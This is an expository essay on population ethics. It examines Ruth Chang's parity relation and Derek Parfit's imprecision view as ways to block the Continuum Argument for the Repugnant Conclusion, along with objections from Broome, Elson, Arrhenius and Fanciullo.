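# Ruth Chang's Parity Relation and the Repugnant Conclusion

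## The argument for the Repugnant Conclusion and the case for parity

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Its best-known problem is the Repugnant Conclusion, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit named in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). This is the claim that for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Most people find this hard to accept. Parfit did too, although he also gave one of the strongest arguments for it, the Continuum Argument. He was still trying to avoid the conclusion in the last paper he finished, *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016). Ruth Chang, whom Parfit encouraged when she was a graduate student, has proposed a different way to avoid it. She holds that two things can be comparable even though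 neither is better and they are not equally good, a relation she calls parity.

The Repugnant Conclusion follows most directly from the utilitarian view that a larger total of happiness is always better. A vast number of nearly empty lives can hold more happiness than a smaller number of rich ones, just as a vast heap of bottles with a drop of milk in each can hold more milk than a few full bottles. But Parfit points out that people who reject this view still face the conclusion if they think that every life worth living makes the world a little better. The nearly empty lives need not be miserable. In the version Parfit calls "Drab Z", they contain nothing bad and very little good; his example was a life of muzak and potatoes. Some people reply that we find the conclusion repugnant only because we cannot picture very large numbers. Parfit answers that we can understand the belief that no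 number of such lives would be enough, even if we cannot picture the number.

### The Continuum Argument

The argument has three premises.

1. *The step premise.* A large enough gain in the number of people can outweigh any slight loss in quality of life.
2. *Transitivity.* If C is better than B, and B is better than A, then C is better than A.
3. *The series.* Enough slight losses, one after another, lead from excellent lives to lives barely worth living.

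It follows that a population at the far end of the series, Z, is better than the one at the start, A.

For example, suppose that a life at level 100 is excellent and a life at level 1 is barely worth living. Each step lowers everyone's level by one and triples the population.

| Population | People | Level of each life |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 100 |
| B | 30 billion | 99 |
| C | 90 billion | 98 |
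| D | 270 billion | 97 |
| … | … | … |
| Z | about 1.7 × 10^57 | 1 |

People in B live almost exactly as well as people in A, and there are 20 billion more of them, so B seems better. In C, well-being is one level lower again, but there are 60 billion more people, all with superb lives, so C seems better than B and therefore better than A. The same reasoning applies to D. Ninety-nine such steps lead to Z (the letters are only labels, and the series can be as fine-grained as anyone likes). The population need not triple at each step. If 30 billion people seem too few to make up for the lost level, the step premise allows any larger number. The levels are not real measurements, and Parfit and Chang go on to question, among other things, whether well-being has a scale like this.

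Anyone who denies that Z is better than A must reject a premise of the argument. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin reject transitivity. Those who keep it must accept that at least one population in the series is not better than its predecessor, because otherwise Z would be better than A. Call the first such population Q and its predecessor P.

Most philosophers have assumed a thesis that Chang calls trichotomy, which says that if two things are comparable, either one is better than the other or they are equally good. That leaves Q worse than P, equally good, or incomparable with it. In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* (2022), Chang argues that none of these is correct.

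Chang imagines P as ten million people with solid middle-class lives and Q as twice as many people with lives very slightly less good. It is hard to believe that Q is worse than P, because a barely noticeable loss to each person would then have to outweigh the existence of ten million more people living almost as well. A defender of the Continuum Argument can also always enlarge Q further.

Equality does not block the Continuum Argument either. A population of 1,000 people at quality 99 is clearly worse than one of 1,000 people at quality 100. Suppose that 1,500 people at quality 99 would be exactly as good as the 1,000 at quality 100. Then 1,501 people at quality 99 would be better than the 1,500, and therefore better than the 1,000 at quality 100, since whatever is better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. A defender of the argument can use the 1,501 people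 as the next step in the series and continue from there.

The remaining possibility is that P and Q are incomparable. Chang introduces a population, P+, with P's quality of life and Q's number of people. P+ is clearly comparable with P, since it has more people at the same level. Q differs from P+ only in having a very slightly lower quality of life, and it seems implausible that so small a difference could make Q incomparable with P. Incomparability would also have an awkward practical consequence. A god choosing which world to create would have good reason to prefer each world to the one before it until reaching Q, where there would be no basis for a justified choice.

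### A fourth relation

Chang responds by replacing trichotomy with tetrachotomy, the thesis that comparable things are better, worse, equally good or on a par. If Q is on a par with P, then Q is not better than P, and the chain from A to Z breaks.

Chang's *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2016) responds to the objection that "incomparable" just means "neither better, nor worse, nor equally good", which would rule out a fourth relation. Chang describes two people comparing the fish they have caught. One has no notion of "equally good" and believes that comparable things must be better or worse than each other. The other replies that a fish and its exact duplicate are surely comparable, though neither is better. The first angler has overlooked a relation, not merely defined a word differently. Believers in trichotomy could be making the same mistake, though the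 story does not show that they are. On this understanding, two things are comparable when some positive relation holds between them, meaning one that describes how they stand to each other and not just how they don't.

Comparisons also need a respect in which to compare. Mozart might be more creative than Michelangelo, but he is not simply better. Populations might be compared with respect to social well-being or beneficence.

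Parity is easiest to confuse with equality, but improving one of two equally good things makes it better than the other, whereas a small improvement to one of two things on a par may leave neither better. Chang explains this through the difference in value between two things. If one is better, the difference is nonzero and favours that one. If they are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference is nonzero but favours neither. If they are incomparable, there is no difference in value between them, not even a difference of zero.

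Two things are incommensurable if no common scale of units measures their value. Achieving a lifetime's goal does more for a life than a gourmet meal does, but there is no unit of well-being by which it does 6.4 times as much. One of two incommensurable things can therefore still be better than the other, so incommensurability alone does not block the Continuum Argument. Confusingly, others use the word more broadly. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), apply it to every case in which none of the three ordinary relations definitely holds, including parity.

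Parity is also different from vagueness. If it is vague whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, the claim that he was is neither definitely true nor definitely false, but if the two are on a par, the claim is false.

Parity has three formal properties:

- It is *symmetric*: if Mozart is on a par with Michelangelo, Michelangelo is on a par with Mozart.
- It is *irreflexive*: Mozart is not on a par with himself, because he is exactly as creative as himself.
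- It is *non-transitive*: a career in law may be on a par with one in philosophy, and the philosophy career on a par with the same law career plus $1,000, yet the better-paid law career is better than the original one.

Equality, by contrast, is reflexive and transitive. Parfit's relation of imprecise equality is non-transitive, like parity, and Chang argues that the two are the same relation.

A sceptic might still suspect that "on a par" is only a label for "comparable but not better, worse or equal", and not a relation in its own right. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, replies with an analogy to colours. We can pick out red as the colour that is not blue, green, orange and so on, but that does not tell us what red is or make it any less a colour than the rest. This reply seems right, but it only answers the objection that parity is defined negatively, and gives no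 reason to believe that anything is on a par with anything else.

### The Small Improvement Argument

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) argues for parity by elimination. She claims that some pairs of things fall outside the three ordinary relations, that some of those pairs are still comparable, and that vagueness does not explain these cases.

Chang begins with an argument that Ronald de Sousa introduced in 1974 and Joseph Raz later used to argue for incomparability. Her example compares a particular career in law with a particular career in philosophy.

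1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The law career with an extra $1,000 of salary is better than the original law career.
3. The improved law career is still not better than the philosophy career.
4. So the two original careers are not equally good. If they were, whatever was better than one would be better than the other.

None of the three ordinary relations holds between the two careers. One might object that one career may be slightly better and we just can't tell which. Chang replies with a case that is harder to explain by ignorance. You taste a sharp, full-bodied coffee and a soothing, fragrant tea, and you judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better to you than the first cup, but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what you could be missing about how they taste to you.

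A critic can accept the claim about drinks but still dispute the one about careers, where nobody has that kind of authority. So Chang adds a version that does not depend on getting any particular comparison right. With a high enough salary, a law career is better than the philosophy career, and with a low enough salary it is worse. Suppose that a single dollar can never turn the worse career into the better one. Then there is a salary in between at which the law career is neither better nor worse. If the two careers were equally good at that salary, fifty cents more would make the law career better and fifty cents less would make it worse. A single dollar would then turn the worse career into the better one, which contradicts the supposition. So the careers are not equally good at that salary either.

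This is a strong argument against equality in the middle of the range. It is weaker against the suggestion that "better" is vague there. Chang recognises this and postpones the issue until later in the paper.

### The Chaining Argument

Raz and others conclude from this that the two careers are incomparable. Chang needs to show that at least some such pairs are comparable, and her case for parity depends mostly on her argument for this. Suppose the test above shows that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other and that they are not equally creative. Now imagine a terrible sculptor, Talentlessi.

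1. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi. He is far more creative.
2. A chain of possible sculptors runs from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each differing from the next by a small change in a single respect.
3. A small change in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one.
4. So Mozart is comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, and with the one above that, and so on up to Michelangelo.

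Mozart and Michelangelo are therefore comparable, yet none of the three ordinary relations holds between them. There must be a fourth.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim about small changes, which Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle, but she allows exceptions to it. Suppose that nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's, so that one outcome is better only if someone gains and no one loses. If you have 10 and I have 9 in one outcome, and you have 9 and I have 10 in the other, the two are incomparable. Raising your 9 to 10 makes the second outcome better, so a small change in one respect has made incomparable outcomes comparable. Chang therefore restricts the principle to cases in which we can trade one respect off against another, and says that we have to check case by case where it applies. This is a real concession, because a believer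 in incomparability may say that musical and sculptural genius can't be traded off. The restriction does less damage to the argument about populations, because the step premise gets its appeal from the thought that more people can make up for a lower quality of life.

The chain argument has another gap, because enough small changes of one kind can introduce a new kind of value, as when repeated pay rises eventually move a lawyer into the upper class. Chang replies that she needs only one chain where this does not happen, and making a sculptor steadily worse seems to be one.

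### Is it all vagueness?

The Chaining Argument closely resembles a sorites argument, a well-known kind of fallacy. Here is an example: someone with £1 is not rich, and adding £1 never makes a person rich who was not rich before, so nobody with a million pounds is rich. This argument fails because "rich" has a vague boundary. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that "comparable with Mozart" may have one too. Perhaps Talentlessi is definitely comparable with Mozart, Michelangelo is definitely incomparable with him, and some sculptors in between are borderline. If so, we would expect the principle about small changes to seem obvious even if it were false, just as it seems obvious that an extra pound makes nobody rich. The principle's intuitive appeal would then be poor evidence that it is true.

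Elson thinks that showing the boundary is not vague would not help Chang. A believer in incomparability would then hold that there is a sharp line somewhere along the chain, and the principle about small changes is simply the denial of that line. Anyone who accepts the principle has already rejected the opposing view, so the rest of the argument adds nothing. Elson does not claim that this shows parity is impossible, or even that the Chaining Argument is definitely a fallacy, only that the argument gives someone who started out believing in incomparability no reason to change their mind.

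Henrik Andersson's *Parity and Comparability* (2016) also challenges the step to comparability. Chang's argument needs this step, because without it she has shown only that sometimes none of trichotomy's three relations holds, which Raz already accepted.

John Broome disagrees at an earlier step. In the volume that Andersson and Herlitz edited, he argues that hard cases are simply cases of vagueness in "better than". He compares a fixed reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Some are definitely redder than the orange, some are definitely not, and for those in between it is vague whether they are redder. Parity and incomparability both require, in addition, a zone of colours that are definitely not redder, definitely not less red, and definitely not equally red. Broome sees no need for such a zone. As we move through the range towards pure red, the colours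 seem to get steadily redder in comparison with the orange. Vagueness can account for this, because the colours are redder on more and more of the acceptable ways of making "redder" precise. In a zone where all three comparisons definitely fail, the steady increase would seem to stop without explanation.

Broome presents this as evidence, not proof, and he had to give up a stronger argument. He once relied on a general principle: if X is definitely not redder than Y, but Y is not definitely not redder than X, then Y is definitely redder than X. That would rule out parity. Elson found a counterexample in his own holiday preferences. He prefers large countries to countries that are not large and otherwise does not care about size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so Ireland is definitely not better than France, while France might or might not be better than Ireland.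 It does not follow that France is definitely better. Broome accepts the counterexample, though he thinks the principle may hold in more ordinary cases.

Chang replies to the vagueness view by contrasting how borderline cases and hard comparisons can be resolved. Suppose Jack has to sort things into two piles and knows every relevant fact. Herbert is a borderline case of baldness, so Jack may decide by a coin toss to put him in the "bald" pile, and if Jill puts him in the other pile, they have no real disagreement. But if they put the claim that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo in different piles, they do disagree, and each can offer arguments. A coin toss would not settle the question. Chang concludes that hard comparisons are not borderline cases.

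This has some force against Broome, and Chang has since defended it against two objections. The first is that a coin seems inappropriate only because so much is at stake. Chang responds with the example of a junior high school poetry prize, where little depends on the result but tossing a coin would still not settle which poem was better. The second is that questions of value have a special kind of vagueness that nobody may settle arbitrarily. She replies that this is no longer vagueness as anyone has explained it. Her opponents therefore need to explain what it is, but she has not quite refuted them. "Bald" is a convenient example because once we set aside practical consequences, there is nothing left to argue about. We can always argue further about the reasons for calling something "better", because the word concerns reasons. A defender of Broome could say that this difference explains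 our reluctance to toss the coin, even if the comparison is vague.

The reply does not answer Elson's objection. He grants, for the sake of argument, that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative". His borderline cases are the sculptors further down the chain, who are borderline between being worse than Mozart and being incomparable with him. If the coin test showed that their status was not vague either, the boundary would have to be sharp or absent, and Chang, in relying on the principle about small changes, would again be assuming what she set out to prove. The coin test does not help with Andersson's target either. If a question remains open after a toss, that may show that the question is not vague, but not that the two things are comparable.

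If Q is neither better than P, nor worse, nor equally good, Parfit's chain from A to Z breaks whether the two are on a par or incomparable. The Chaining Argument, if it succeeds, would also show that P and Q are comparable, so someone choosing between them would still have a basis for the choice. Chang's argument from P+ that they are not incomparable rests on the same principle about small changes, so Elson's objection threatens it too.

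## Parfit's answer from imprecision

Parfit also answers the Continuum Argument by denying the step premise. He holds that when two things differ greatly in kind, there is often no exact truth about how their values compare. He first suggested this in *Reasons and Persons*, where he called it "rough comparability". For example, it need not be true either that one of Proust and Keats was the greater writer or that they were exactly equally great. In his 2016 paper, Parfit calls this imprecision and uses it to defend the view, which many philosophers dismiss, that enough excellent lives are better than any number of lives barely worth living.

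### Value without a scale

Some comparisons of value are precise. If one ordeal lasts twice as long as another and the pain is equally intense, it might be exactly twice as bad. But if two ordeals differ greatly in both length and intensity, Parfit thinks there is no exact answer about how much worse one is, because no scale weighs length against intensity. He thinks the truth itself is imprecise, even for someone who knew all the facts, and that this imprecision does not come from vagueness in the word "worse".

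Parfit thinks people overlook this because they picture the value of things as positions on a line, which he calls the Linear Model. On this model, if one thing starts out better than another and smoothly deteriorates until it is worse, the two must be exactly equal at some moment, because a point moving down a line passes through every position on the way. Parfit replies that two things very different in kind could not be exactly equal at any moment, so their values are not like positions on a line, or like real numbers, which are just as exact. He supports this with an example from Chang. Bach was clearly greater than many bad scientists, and Einstein was clearly greater than many bad composers, so we can compare people across the two fields. But nobody who realises this starts to think that Bach and Einstein might be *exactly* equally great.

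Parfit calls two things imprecisely equally good if neither is better than the other, but some third thing could be better or worse than one of them without being better or worse than the other. For example, being a fairly successful writer might not be worse for you than being a doctor, and being a doctor might not be worse than being a slightly more successful writer. But being a fairly successful writer would be worse than being a slightly more successful one. So "not worse than" and "not better than" are not transitive, although "better than" still is.

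### The Imprecise Lexical View

Parfit wants to keep what he calls the Simple View, that if a person's life is worth living, their existence is good in itself and makes the world in one way better. He adds that this value does not diminish as the number of people grows. If it did, the Repugnant Conclusion would be easier to avoid, because the combined value of lives barely worth living might approach an upper limit, as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on approaches one. Parfit objects that each additional life full of suffering is as bad as the last, however many there already are, and he finds it implausible to treat good lives differently.

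Parfit adds a claim of lexical superiority to the Simple View: the existence of enough people with a high quality of life is better than the existence of any number of people whose lives, though worth living, are in certain ways much less good. Together these claims make up the Imprecise Lexical View. They contradict each other on the Linear Model. If every drab life adds the same amount of value, the total rises without limit as lives are added, but lexical superiority requires the total to stay below A's position on the line. Parfit concludes that we should reject the Linear Model.

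This removes only part of the difficulty. James Fanciullo (2019), in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, points out that if no number of drab lives could be better than A, then A is an upper limit on how good those lives can be together. So Parfit must drop the claim that their value has no upper limit. He can still say that every additional life makes the world better, though it is less clear what "non-diminishing" means when there are no numbers to add up.

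The usual objection to lexical views is that the superiority has to begin somewhere. If excellent lives are lexically better than drab ones, it seems that some quality of life must be lexically better than a quality just below it, which is hard to believe. Parfit answers with a series of imaginary people who stop developing at younger and younger ages. He makes two claims about them:

- *Claim (B):* The best adult lives are not lexically better than the best lives of people who stop developing at 12, which are not lexically better than the best lives of people who stop at 11, and so on down to 3, 2 or 1.
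- *Claim (C):* The best adult lives are lexically better than the best lives of people who stop developing as babies or young children.

Claim (C) is easy to accept even when applied to a single person's life. Few of us would give up the best adult life for a much longer one with only the pleasures of a baby. If "not better than" were transitive, claim (B) would rule out claim (C). But it isn't transitive when comparisons are imprecise, so both claims can be true.

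A simple rule, much cruder than anything Parfit proposes, shows that such a view is consistent. In the series of populations from level 100 down to level 1, one population is better than another if its level is more than ten higher, whatever their sizes, or if it is ahead in level or size and not behind in the other. Otherwise neither is better. Then A, at level 100, is better than any population at level 89 or below, however large, but no population is better than a larger one at the next level down. "Better than" is transitive on this rule, and adding people at the same level always makes a population better, yet no population at level 1 is better than A, however large it is. The rule draws an exact boundary at level 89. Parfit softens such boundaries by allowing zones in which it is indeterminate whether one population is better than another or only imprecisely equal to it.

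### Neighbouring populations

Parfit rejects the step premise by asserting claim (D), that the larger and slightly worse-off populations "would not be better, but would at most be imprecisely equally good". He also says that they would not be worse, so neither the slight loss of quality nor the gain in numbers outweighs the other. Taken literally, these claims apply to every step in the series. Even at the first step, thirty billion people at level 99 would not be better than ten billion at level 100, and neither would thirty trillion. Elsewhere he says only that "many" of the worlds in the series would be imprecisely equally good.

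Chang's reading of Parfit includes two claims that he does not make: that the series starts with a run of improvements, and that some population in it is lexically better than the next. Claim (B) rules out the second for Parfit's series of people who stop developing. In her 2016 paper, Chang describes a range of imprecisely equal populations followed by one that is lexically worse than the one just before it. In a note to her 2022 paper, she allows that Parfit may instead regard all the later neighbours as imprecisely equal, but thinks a sharp boundary would remain. The simple rule above has no sharp drop between neighbours, so the Imprecise Lexical View does not need one.

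Claim (D) is still hard to believe near the top of the series. Parfit replies that an argument fails if rejecting one of its premises is less implausible than accepting its conclusion, and he finds claim (D) less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion. He also distrusts the step premise because it makes us consider only a single small step. Many acts that overheat the atmosphere likewise seem harmless because we consider the slight effect of each one separately. The step premise also leads to another implausible conclusion. A series of small steps leads from humans back through our evolutionary ancestors to the earliest sentient animals, so the same reasoning implies that enough animals with slight pleasures, like those of lizards basking in the sun, would be better than many people living the best human lives.

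In *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, Broome (2025) argues that Parfit did not need imprecision. In Parfit's official wording, the premise is only that for any population, some larger one with slightly worse lives would be better. The slight losses could keep shrinking, and if they were 10 levels, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, a series starting at 100 would never get down to 80, let alone to 1. Reaching Z requires the stronger premise that *any* slight loss can be outweighed, and Broome sees no good reason to accept that.

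This is a fair criticism of the wording, although Parfit also states the stronger premise in the same paper. But imprecision still helps. If the series descends by equal small losses and Z is not better than A, then at some step no gain in numbers makes up for the loss. If all comparisons were precise, and more people at the same level were always better, the larger population at that step would be worse than its predecessor, however large it was. Parfit finds that very implausible. With imprecision, he can say that the larger population is not better without saying that it is worse.

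### Raised A Plus

Parfit then considers an argument that is harder for him to answer, because it supports the step premise instead of assuming it. It compares three populations:

| Population | Level of the first N people | Level of a million times N others |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | (do not exist) |
| Raised A Plus | 101 | 95 |
| B | 99 | 99 |

Raised A Plus seems better than A, because its first N people are better off than anyone in A and everyone else has an excellent life. B seems better than Raised A Plus, because it has the same number of people and more total well-being, shared equally. For each person who loses two levels, a million people gain four. So B is better than A. The same reasoning leads from B to a larger population at level 98, and eventually to Z.

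Parfit accepts that Raised A Plus is better than A, so he has to deny that B is better than Raised A Plus. He suggests that they are imprecisely equally good. B is better in utilitarian and egalitarian terms but worse in qualitative terms, because the best things in people's lives are slightly worse. He concedes that this is not plausible in itself, since the best lives fall only from level 101 to level 99, but he thinks the Repugnant Conclusion would be much harder to believe. His answer is more plausible for a similar argument in which the best lives fall from level 200 to level 2, and art, science and deep friendship disappear.

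Parfit is right that we can reject a premise because of what it implies, but this shows only that *some* premise is false. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* (2022), notes that Parfit's claim would also have to be less implausible than the other ways of avoiding the conclusion. One alternative is that a life adds value only if it is above a critical level that is higher than the level at which it becomes worth living. Parfit rejects this view, but he does not compare its drawbacks with those of denying that B is better than Raised A Plus.

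Parfit's appeal to a conflict of values was a late change. In the lecture on which his paper is based, he suggested that populations are less precisely comparable simply because they contain different numbers of people. Gustaf Arrhenius (2016) examined that version in *Population Ethics and Different-Number-Based Imprecision*. It cannot explain imprecision between Raised A Plus and B, which contain the same number of people. Arrhenius had urged Parfit to attribute imprecision to conflicts between values instead, and reports that Parfit later told him he had changed the paper because of this criticism.

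Arrhenius doubts that the new version works either, because B and Raised A Plus may not conflict. In B, the best things are slightly worse for N people, but they may be better for a million times as many, which could be why those people rise from 95 to 99. Quality would then count in favour of B too. Parfit could restore the conflict by giving special weight to the very best lives. But he says that caring about quality does not make us elitists who care most about the best-off, and it is hard to see what else could outweigh so large a gain.

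Arrhenius develops this point with a principle he calls Non-Elitism. Suppose that one of the best-off people loses slightly and some of the worst-off each gain at least as much, so that they all end up at the same level. Non-Elitism holds that this is an improvement if there are enough gainers, no matter who else exists at the levels in between. Applying the principle once for each person at level 101 turns Raised A Plus into B. If a million gainers for each loser are too few, the argument can use more. To block the argument for Z, Parfit must say that somewhere in the series no number of gainers would be enough. This is the most serious objection to his answer, because nobody in the comparison loses more than a little.

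### Getting to Z without losing quality

Parfit's imprecision comes from trade-offs between quality of life and other values. Arrhenius and Fanciullo each describe a way for lives to be barely worth living that may not involve such a trade-off.

Arrhenius challenges Parfit's answer with a case that includes suffering. In what Parfit calls Roller-Coaster Z, people's lives contain all the good things found in A, but also so much that is bad that they are barely worth living. Such a life might be sixty splendid years followed by twenty of horrible suffering. If the best things stay the same all the way from A to Roller-Coaster Z, Parfit's conflict between quality and quantity never arises, and his argument does not rule out that Roller-Coaster Z is better than A. Parfit mentions this case but sets it aside. He cannot simply accept that Roller-Coaster Z is better than A and deny only that Drab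 Z, his world of muzak and potatoes, is better than A. Some version of Drab Z has as many people as Roller-Coaster Z, all slightly better off. That version is surely better than Roller-Coaster Z, and would therefore be better than A.

Parfit's best reply may be that this series involves another kind of imprecision. Weighing more suffering in each life against a larger number of lives seems at least as inexact as weighing the length of an ordeal against its intensity. But he did not develop this reply, and his remarks about art and friendship would not support it.

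Fanciullo describes a series of populations in which the quality of life stays the same as in A, but each population is larger than the last and its members live less long, until they live for a single minute of ecstasy. Since only length and numbers change, Fanciullo argues, the comparisons are precise, and each population is better than the one before if it contains more life of that quality in total. So the last population, a version of what Parfit calls Short-Lived Z, is better than A. Parfit might not mind this conclusion, because he finds it significantly less repugnant than the Repugnant Conclusion.

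Fanciullo then adds a hundred drab years to each life and spreads the minute of ecstasy through them. Nothing good is lost, so there is no trade-off to create imprecision, and the new population seems better than Short-Lived Z and therefore better than A. But these lives are almost the same as those in Drab Z, with about 0.6 seconds of ecstasy added per year. One could object that the drab years make the lives worse by lowering their average quality. Fanciullo replies that on this view, adding a little torture to a life could be better than adding a great deal of drabness.

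The weaker part of this argument is the claim that shortening a life leaves its quality unchanged. Parfit's examples of the best things in life include deep friendships and bringing up children well, which take years. Fanciullo suggests that each minute-long life could come with the memories of a longer one, but remembering that you brought up children is not the same as having done it. If these goods disappear as lives get shorter, the series does involve a loss of quality, and Parfit can appeal to imprecision again. The argument is stronger if the lives in A are excellent mainly because of how they feel. Parfit also grants that some of the best things in life would remain in Short-Lived Z, and that may be all Fanciullo needs. Fanciullo could also put the whole ecstatic minute at the start of a life, followed by a hundred drab years, and that life would still be very close to one in Drab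 Z. Objecting that ecstasy is worth less in half-second bursts would therefore not help much.

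## Chang's answer from parity

Like Parfit, Chang rejects the step premise. She thinks that somewhere in the series, a population is on a par with the one before it.

### A difference that favours neither side

Chang's model of parity depends on differences that have a size but favour neither side. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang introduces the idea with two routes to London, one through Oxford and one through Cambridge. We can ask whether their journey times differ by more than an hour without asking which route is quicker. Similarly, the absolute difference between 3 and 5 is 2, whichever number we start from. In these cases there is also a fact about which route is quicker or which number is larger. Chang proposes that differences in value sometimes have a size even though neither item is better.

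If P, with its higher quality of life, is on a par with the more populous Q, then they differ in social well-being, but the difference favours neither. The size of this difference need not be expressed in units. In her 2016 paper, Chang suggests ranking the differences themselves. For example, Mozart and Michelangelo might differ less in creativity than Mozart and the terrible sculptor Talentlessi. On this model, someone choosing between P and Q has sufficient reason to choose either because the difference favours neither. They would also have sufficient reason to choose either if P and Q were equally good, but that would be because there was no difference.

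It is less clear what gives such a difference its size. Chang says that the difference between Mozart and Michelangelo has a size because their creativity takes such different forms. But in the same paper she argues that coffee with whisky and coffee with chocolate could be exactly equally enjoyable, if enjoyment does not allow very fine distinctions. The drinks would be very different, yet the difference in their value would be zero, so a difference in kind is not enough. The model does not specify what else is needed. It helps to explain what parity would be, but it gives a sceptic little reason to believe that parity exists.

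### Why P and Q should be comparable

Chang's argument from P+ has a counterpart that starts from another population, Q-. Below, 60 and 59 are only labels for a quality of life and a very slightly lower one.

| Population | Quality of life | People |
|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 10 million |
| Q | 59 | 20 million |
| P+ | 60 | 20 million |
| Q- | 59 | 10 million |

P+ is better than P because it has more people at the same level, and better than Q because it has the same number of people living better lives. Q- is worse than both for the opposite reasons. So P+ and Q- are each comparable with both P and Q, and Chang asks how P and Q could then be incomparable.

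This is not decisive on its own. In the earlier example, you have 10 and I have 9 in one outcome, the numbers are swapped in the other, and nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's. Both outcomes are worse than one in which we both have 10 and better than one in which we both have 9, yet they are incomparable with each other. Chang therefore needs the principle about small changes from the Chaining Argument. Q- is comparable with Q, and P differs from Q- only in that its quality of life is slightly higher, so by that principle P is comparable with Q too.

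It is consistent to rely on small changes here but not in the Continuum Argument, because the two principles are about different relations. On the step premise, a small loss of quality, together with enough extra people, always makes a population *better*. Chang's principle implies only that a small change leaves two populations *comparable*, and they could still be related in any of the four ways. Small changes often affect which of those relations holds. If two sums of money are equal, adding a penny to one makes it larger, but we can still compare them. Applying the step premise ninety-nine times leads to the conclusion that Z is better than A, while applying Chang's principle as many times shows only that Z is comparable with A, which anyone who thinks that A is better already accepts.

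This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the principle could still be false. Chang uses it only once here, and a principle that fails at one step in a hundred would usually hold in a single use. However, she uses it at the step where the series stops improving, which is where a believer in incomparability would expect it to fail. P+ is in no way worse than P, whereas Q is better in one way and worse in another, so the believer can say the principle fails because values conflict only in the second comparison. Chang could reply that values conflict in the same way between A and B, so if B is clearly better than A, conflict alone does not make populations incomparable.

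Chang also argues that incomparability would make the series very strange. Neighbours would be comparable, then incomparable, then perhaps comparable again, although each step involves the same kind of change. But her own answer has a similar pattern. Steps are improvements at first, then neighbours are on a par, and later steps may be improvements again. This shift is less drastic because all the neighbours remain comparable, but it still needs explaining.

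### The zone of parity

Chang illustrates parity by writing populations as pairs, with quality first and number second. If A is (100, 1000), then B, at (99, 1000), is worse. Chang suggests that if people are added to B, (99, 1500) and (99, 1501) could both be on a par with A, even though (99, 1501) is the better of the two. Adding people can therefore move B from worse than A to on a par with A without the two ever being equal.

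In the case Chang treats as hardest for her answer, the series begins with improvements. It then enters a zone, from around P to around S, where each population is on a par with its predecessor. After that, the improvements may resume. The edges of the zone may be indeterminate, and there may be several such zones.

One parity step is not enough if A is better than Z. Chang credits the proof to Toby Handfield:

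1. Suppose that A is better than Z, and that the step from P to Q is the only one that is not an improvement.
2. Every step from A to P is an improvement, so P is better than A.
3. Every step from Q to Z is an improvement, so Z is better than Q.
4. P is therefore better than A, which is better than Z, which is better than Q. By transitivity, P is better than Q.
5. But P and Q were supposed to be on a par, which is a contradiction.

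A second parity step removes the contradiction. If P is on a par with Q, and Q is on a par with the next population, R, the same reasoning shows only that P is better than R, which is possible because parity is not transitive.

The proof assumes that A is better than Z. Breaking the chain blocks Parfit's argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, but it does not by itself show that A is better than Z, or even that Z is not better than A. For example, a law career might be on a par with a philosophy career, and the same law career with an enormous salary might be better than both. In the series "law, philosophy, very well-paid law", the first step is not an improvement, but the last career is still better than the first. The belief that A is better than Z therefore needs separate support, such as the conviction that no number of drab lives could make up for the loss of everything excellent. Chang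 describes how A could be better, with value falling through several zones of parity, like terraces, or through a single zone, like a cliff. This shows how the belief could fit with parity, but does not argue for it.

### Compensation

Chang prefers parity to other ways of breaking the chain mainly because of a principle she calls Compensation. Under this principle, a large gain in quantity can make up for a small loss in quality, so that the result is not worse and still comparable. Suppose you run out of vanilla while making a chocolate cake and add orange essence instead. The orange may make up for the missing vanilla without making the cake better than usual or exactly as good. If trichotomy were true, making up for a loss would require a result that is equal or better, and adding a few more people would turn an equal result into a better one. Parity allows the result to be on a par instead,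 so Chang can accept that the extra people make up for the loss at every step without accepting that Z is better than A.

According to Chang, the rival answers must give up Compensation. If P and Q are incomparable, adding people to Q compensates for nothing and is more like replacing the vanilla with a ton of cement. If it is indeterminate how they compare, there is only what Chang calls an indeterminate failure of compensation. If P is lexically superior to Q, no number of extra people would be enough to compensate.

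But this version of Compensation is weaker than the thought that makes the Continuum Argument attractive, which is that B is *better* than A, not merely that it isn't worse. Chang considers a stronger principle, that enough extra people always make the result better, and calls it "arguably false". She points out that doubling the number of people with crummy lives is not obviously better than having the original number with slightly better ones. This is convincing near the bottom of the series, but it does less to explain why a step higher up would fail to be an improvement. Even on Chang's view, anyone who finds every step an improvement has to give up part of that judgment.

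If Parfit treats neighbouring populations as imprecisely equal, Compensation also gives Chang no advantage over him. Compensation requires only that Q be comparable with P and not worse than it, and imprecise equality meets both conditions. Chang's objection applies only if Parfit believes that some population is lexically superior to the next one, and he seems to deny this in his text.

### Doing without lexical superiority

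Chang argues that Parfit's appeal to lexical superiority makes his answer too narrow, because similar arguments can lead to false conclusions even when lexical superiority is absent. Her example begins with 1,000 people living upper-class lives. Each step makes everyone's life very slightly worse and adds one person, until about 1,050 people are living lower-class lives. If every step were an improvement, the last population would be better than the first, which seems false. But the upper-class lives are not lexically superior to the lower-class ones, since 10^100 lower-class lives might well be better than 1,000 upper-class ones. Lexical superiority therefore cannot explain where the argument fails, but a zone of parity could.

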